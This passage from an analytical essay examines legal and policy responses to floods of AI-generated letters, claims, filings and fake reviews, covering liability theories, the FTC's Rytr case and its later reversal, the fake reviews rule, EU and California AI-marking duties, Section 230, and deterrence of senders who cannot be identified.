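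Neither method solves the problem for benefit claims or lawsuits. Ten thousand families may rely on the same rule, but each has its own income and circumstances and is owed a decision. AI could summarise the files or check them for missing documents, and some American courts are trying it on debt cases and routine tasks. According to Shah and Levy, federal judges may not use it to draft opinions. A British Columbia appeal judge warned in October 2026 that courts can't give AI filings "an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But somebody has to look at a filing before deciding it doesn't deserve a hearing.

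More staff would help with every form of volume, but hiring only postpones overload if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Hiring is also unusually hard for courts because only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it last created many in 1990. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who handle part of the federal courts' work, or to a new lower court that would rely heavily on AI.

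A benefits agency has more freedom. It can hire ordinary officials, and the number of valid claims is limited by the number of families entitled to the money. If AI leads all of them to apply, the agency will need enough staff to handle their claims, or a simpler form that takes less time to check.

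## Legal liability for volume

A public body that must read every letter and decide every claim might well want someone else to pay for the extra work AI output creates. If courts made the sender or the model provider pay, the threat of having to pay again might also prevent another surge. Two theories from law and economics help decide who should pay.

### Who can prevent a flood most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm.

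Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a client's false accounts. Kraakman's conditions for this kind of liability are roughly as follows:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
- The gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it.
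- They can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoers look for a way round them.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The table compares what each party could do about three floods.

| | One sender with 10,000 invented names | 10,000 residents with three letters each | 10,000 families with valid benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Can simply stop | Doesn't know how many others are writing | Would lose money they are entitled to |
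| Model provider | Can close the account | Has no reason to notice | Has no reason to notice |
| Carrier | Can block a bulk mailing from a few addresses | Has no reason to notice | Has no reason to notice |
| Receiver | Can check the names, at some expense | Can ask for one letter each, or run a poll | Can simplify the form or hire staff |

The sender who uses invented names is the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody can find that sender, Kraakman's theory gives some support for making the provider liable, since the provider earns money from the letters and may have them all in one account. But the sender can switch to an open-weight model, so the provider can't reliably prevent the flood. The council's email host is a better gatekeeper because every emailed letter has to pass through it.

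Gatekeeper liability doesn't fit the residents' letters or the benefit claims, because nobody has misbehaved in either case. The council is probably the cheapest cost avoider for the letters, since only it knows the total. For the benefit claims, the aim should be to reduce the delay rather than the number of claims, and only the agency can do that. Holding a receiver responsible in this way means leaving it to bear its own costs, as it does now.

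### Ten thousand lawful contributions

If the council brought an ordinary negligence case anyway, it would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If one resident had written nothing, 29,997 letters would still have arrived, and the staff can read only 5,000. The same argument protects each of the five providers, because 24,000 letters would still have arrived without that provider.

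Courts can relax this test when several causes together are more than enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, excludes liability for a trivial contribution to such a group. Three letters out of 30,000 would surely count as trivial. A provider's 6,000 letters might not, but the council would still have to show that the provider was careless in writing ordinary letters for ordinary customers.

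Foreseeability is also hard to establish. A resident can't predict that 9,999 other people will write in the same month, and a provider can predict only that its customers will sometimes overload an office, not which one or when. The council's case would be stronger if it had warned the provider about a particular account and the provider had done nothing.

The type of loss is another obstacle. US courts often refuse to compensate for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and governments generally can't recover the cost of ordinary public services through such cases. A journal suing over its editors' lost working hours would avoid the second rule but could still face the first.

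Even if the council won, the court would have to divide the damages among the senders. Suppose the council hires temporary staff to read the extra 25,000 letters. At ten minutes a letter and $20 an hour, this costs about $83,000. Divided equally across all 30,000 letters, that is $2.78 a letter, or $8.33 per resident. But the people who sent the first 5,000 letters could argue that they caused no overload and owe nothing, which would raise everyone else's share to $3.33 a letter. Suing 10,000 people for these amounts would cost far more than it recovered.

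### Market shares, penalties and taxes

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof of which one caused a particular injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and nobody could tell which manufacturer had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed damages to be divided among manufacturers in proportion to their market share.

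The council could ask the five providers to pay in the same way. If open-weight models on private computers had written a fifth of the letters, the providers would owe 16% each and the council would bear the rest. However, the DES manufacturers had all sold a drug that the plaintiff said was defective, and a polite letter about a library is not defective. Dividing liability by market share could also give providers the wrong incentive. If a court used their shares of all chatbot business, a provider that persuaded its users to send fewer letters would pay the same percentage as before.

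A legislature could instead set a penalty for each message, as American law does for illegal telephone calls, which would avoid having to measure the harm. But the law would have to define an offence. If sending a letter were the offence, a resident who sent three sincere letters would owe $1,500 at the telephone rate of $500 each. The law could exempt the first few letters, but then it would not affect the 10,000 residents, who each send only a few.

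A tax on AI output wouldn't require anyone to find an offender. Economists recommend taxing pollution at a rate equal to the harm done by each extra unit. The harm from an extra letter depends on where it goes, and is close to zero at an office with time to spare. But the provider usually doesn't know the destination, so it would have to charge everyone the same rate.

A low tax on all AI output could raise money for courts and agencies, but it would do little to reduce what they receive. GPT-6 Luna can write all 30,000 letters for about $10, so a 10% tax would add $1. A tax high enough to cover the council's reading time would increase Luna's price about 10,000-fold and make most other uses unaffordable. Users who ran open-weight models themselves would be very hard to tax.

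### Rytr's unlimited reviews

The best-known attempt to hold a provider responsible for volume was the FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. Customers could choose from 43 types of text, including emails, articles and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". The *Complaint* lists prices of $9 a month for 100,000 characters and $29 for unlimited output.

A customer who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The customer had supplied none of these details. The $9 plan would allow about 400 such reviews a month, at about 250 characters each.

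The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers to the unlimited plan had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, including one who generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day, for less than a tenth of a cent each.

Rytr knew more about these texts than the maker of a general chatbot would have, because the customer had selected the "Testimonial & Review" feature. It could count the reviews generated in each account, and it could have limited them without affecting customers who used Rytr to write emails. But it had no record of whether a customer posted a review.

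In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of two violations of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It argued that Rytr had given customers the means to deceive people. It also argued that the service was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, harming shoppers and honest competitors. Consumer Reports (2024), which supported the case, thought the harm was foreseeable because misleading reviews were the likely use of the service.

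Rytr agreed to a settlement that banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The Federal Register notice (2024) also lists reporting duties and an expected duration of 20 years for the order, but no fine. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to two in December 2024.

The settlement did not limit volume. Consumer groups had asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) declined, saying the ban was broad enough. Rytr could therefore keep selling unlimited text, and a customer might still have generated reviews with one of its other tools.

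### Pencils, paper and printers

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. Ferguson objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that people can use almost any tool to deceive, including pencils, paper and printers. He compared Rytr with the makers of Betamax video recorders. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to hold the makers liable for customers' copyright violations, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

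Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker can sometimes be liable, for example when the tool has no reasonable lawful use, or when the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that a particular customer will use it to break the law. He thought neither applied to Rytr, since an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct it.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the lack of evidence of harm. The FTC had not identified any review that someone had posted, or said how long most of the heavy users took to generate their reviews. Holyoak saw value even in a draft with invented details. For example, a draft saying that a dog shampoo reduced shedding might remind an owner to mention that their own dog had started to shed more.

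This is a good defence of the tool, but it doesn't explain 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. Nobody could have owned and tried that many handbags and watches. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

The FTC could have made a stronger case by searching review sites for exact copies of Rytr's output. Even a few hundred matches from one account would have answered the objection that nobody had shown that any of the reviews were published. A narrower order could then have required Rytr to investigate customers who generated more than, for example, 100 reviews a month, which would have left honest reviewers alone.

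### The FTC changes its mind

By late 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. In July of that year, the Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents. The FTC said that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using its reviews illegally. Rytr's records of customers who generated thousands of reviews were not enough to make it liable. On unfairness, the FTC found that the complaint had not adequately alleged likely harm or properly compared harms and benefits. It concluded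 that an order not based on a violation could only burden innovation.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* accused the agency of putting technology companies' profits over people. The change of administration partly explains the reversal, since the allegations were the same as in 2024. But the dissents already contained the legal objections before the AI Action Plan existed.

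Rytr settled the case in 2024 and agreed to the cancellation in 2025, so no court ruled on either version of the FTC's reasoning. Other companies can't tell from either decision how a judge would rule.

Ferguson's knowledge test may still allow action against a provider. If a review site sent the provider copies of 500 fake reviews from one account, the provider would struggle to deny that it had reason to know about the deception. But notice would make no difference for the residents' letters, because the provider would learn only that its customers were writing to their council.

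### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC also has a rule against fake reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024. It applies mainly to the businesses that produce or benefit from the reviews. A business may not create or sell fake reviews, or buy reviews that it knew or should have known were false. "Business" includes individuals who sell products or services (Federal Register, 2024), so the rule covers a freelance seller of fake reviews.

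According to FTC staff guidance, ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they write, and a shop that merely hosts reviews doesn't have to check them. Only public authorities can enforce the rule, because it gives nobody else a right to sue. When a business has paid someone to obtain reviews, the staff mention an unusually large number in a very short time as a warning sign. The volume is evidence that the reviews may be false, but a thousand honest reviews in one day would not break the rule.

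The FTC's rule on fake reviews probably would not have covered what the agency alleged about Rytr, because the FTC defines a consumer review as one published on a website, and the complaint did not identify any published review. The rule would cover a moving company that bought 83,000 fake reviews and posted them, whichever model wrote them. The company is also easier to find than whoever typed the prompts, because it has a name, a telephone number and customers.

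On the day it cancelled the Rytr order, the FTC warned ten companies about possible violations of the Consumer Reviews Rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. At that rate, 83,000 fake reviews could in theory cost $4.4 billion, far more than most companies could pay.

Up to then, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors and rewarding customers for five-star reviews. The FTC also alleged that TruHeight had used bots to run fake social media profiles. The final order, which also covers unsupported health claims, imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals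 have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest.

The next month, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that employed no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports allegations that the defendants wrote fake reviews and bought others. In both cases the authorities could trace the reviews to a business that was taking customers' money.

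### Duties to mark AI content

Some new laws require providers to mark what their systems produce. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and recognise as AI-generated. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so it may not cover a letter that AI merely corrected.

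The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give systems already on the market four more months. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives their deadline as 2 December 2026, while systems placed on the market on or after 2 August had to comply from 2 August. Both dates have now passed. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

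In June the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply, including how to label text that informs the public. CADE's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* says the labelling guidance is aimed particularly at content without meaningful human review. A resident who sends a private letter to the council does not have to label it.

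California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in the output and provide a free detection tool. An amendment in October 2025 postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not help a council that receives 30,000 letters, though it could help a website that receives large numbers of AI images.

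Neither law fully exempts open-weight models. The EU's exemption for free and open-source AI does not extend to Article 50. However, Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, meaning usable products, so it would cover a company that builds a chatbot from open weights but may not cover a developer that publishes only the weights. California requires companies that license their systems to make licensees preserve the system's ability to include the disclosures. From January 2027, the amended California law also forbids websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering systems without the required disclosures.

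These duties will be hard to enforce against someone who downloads a model and removes the marking software. Marks also don't by themselves reduce the number of letters that arrive.

### Immunity for a model's own words

American providers might also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A review site can use it as a defence when a customer posts a false review.

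A chatbot company is in a weaker position because the law treats anyone who helps create or develop information, even in part, as a provider of that information. The company could argue that its model only rearranged what the user typed, which might work if the model had corrected a spelling mistake, but the Rytr customer had typed nothing about a shinier coat. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection.

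No US court appears to have ruled through the end of 2025 that Section 230 protects a company from claims over its own model's text. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a false statement by ChatGPT, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The Rytr cancellation did not rely on Section 230 either.

Section 230 immunity would matter most in lawsuits over the content of a text, such as a lie about a competitor. A council that sued only over the number of letters it received would have a weak case even without that immunity.

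### Senders whom nobody can find

A penalty deters only people who expect to pay it. The expected payment is roughly

chance of being caught × the smaller of the penalty and what the sender can pay

Suppose a sender expects to earn $5,000 from 30,000 illegal messages and has $20,000 that a court could seize. At $500 a message, the penalty is $15 million, but the court can collect only $20,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, the sender expects to pay $200. Tripling the penalty would not change that amount, but a 30% chance of being caught would raise it to $6,000, more than the sender expects to earn.

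Identifying senders helps more than raising penalties they already can't pay. CAN-SPAM did little about spammers who hid behind hijacked computers, whereas call signatures led investigators to Lingo Telecom within months. A sender abroad may be almost as safe as an anonymous one, because a foreign court may enforce an American judgment slowly or not at all.

If the sender used an open-weight model, investigators have no provider's records to search. They can still trace payments, as researchers did with spammers' banks, but a political campaign under invented names may not bring in any money. Residents who sign their own names are the easiest senders to find, and they have broken no law.

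### What the warned companies did next

The fake-review cases show that the FTC can sometimes find a business behind fake reviews and make it pay, but not whether there are now fewer fake reviews. Nobody knows how many businesses buy them, so the chance of being caught could be one in fifty or one in ten thousand. A rise in cases could mean more violations, better detection or more effort by the FTC.

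The FTC could test whether its ten warning letters reduced suspicious reviews by counting them before and after December 2025, both for the ten recipients and for similar companies that received no letter. Outsiders can't do this because the FTC did not name the recipients. The comparison would miss any effect on companies that changed their behaviour after reading about the letters.

Researchers could also use the Rytr settlement to test Holyoak's fear that other companies would respond by withdrawing useful products. They could use archived websites to count the AI writing tools that advertised a review generator before September 2024, during the following 15 months, and after the FTC cancelled the order. If many withdrew the feature and later brought it back, the order probably influenced them. Researchers would still have to count the reviews on shopping sites, because the tools' customers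 could have used a general chatbot instead.
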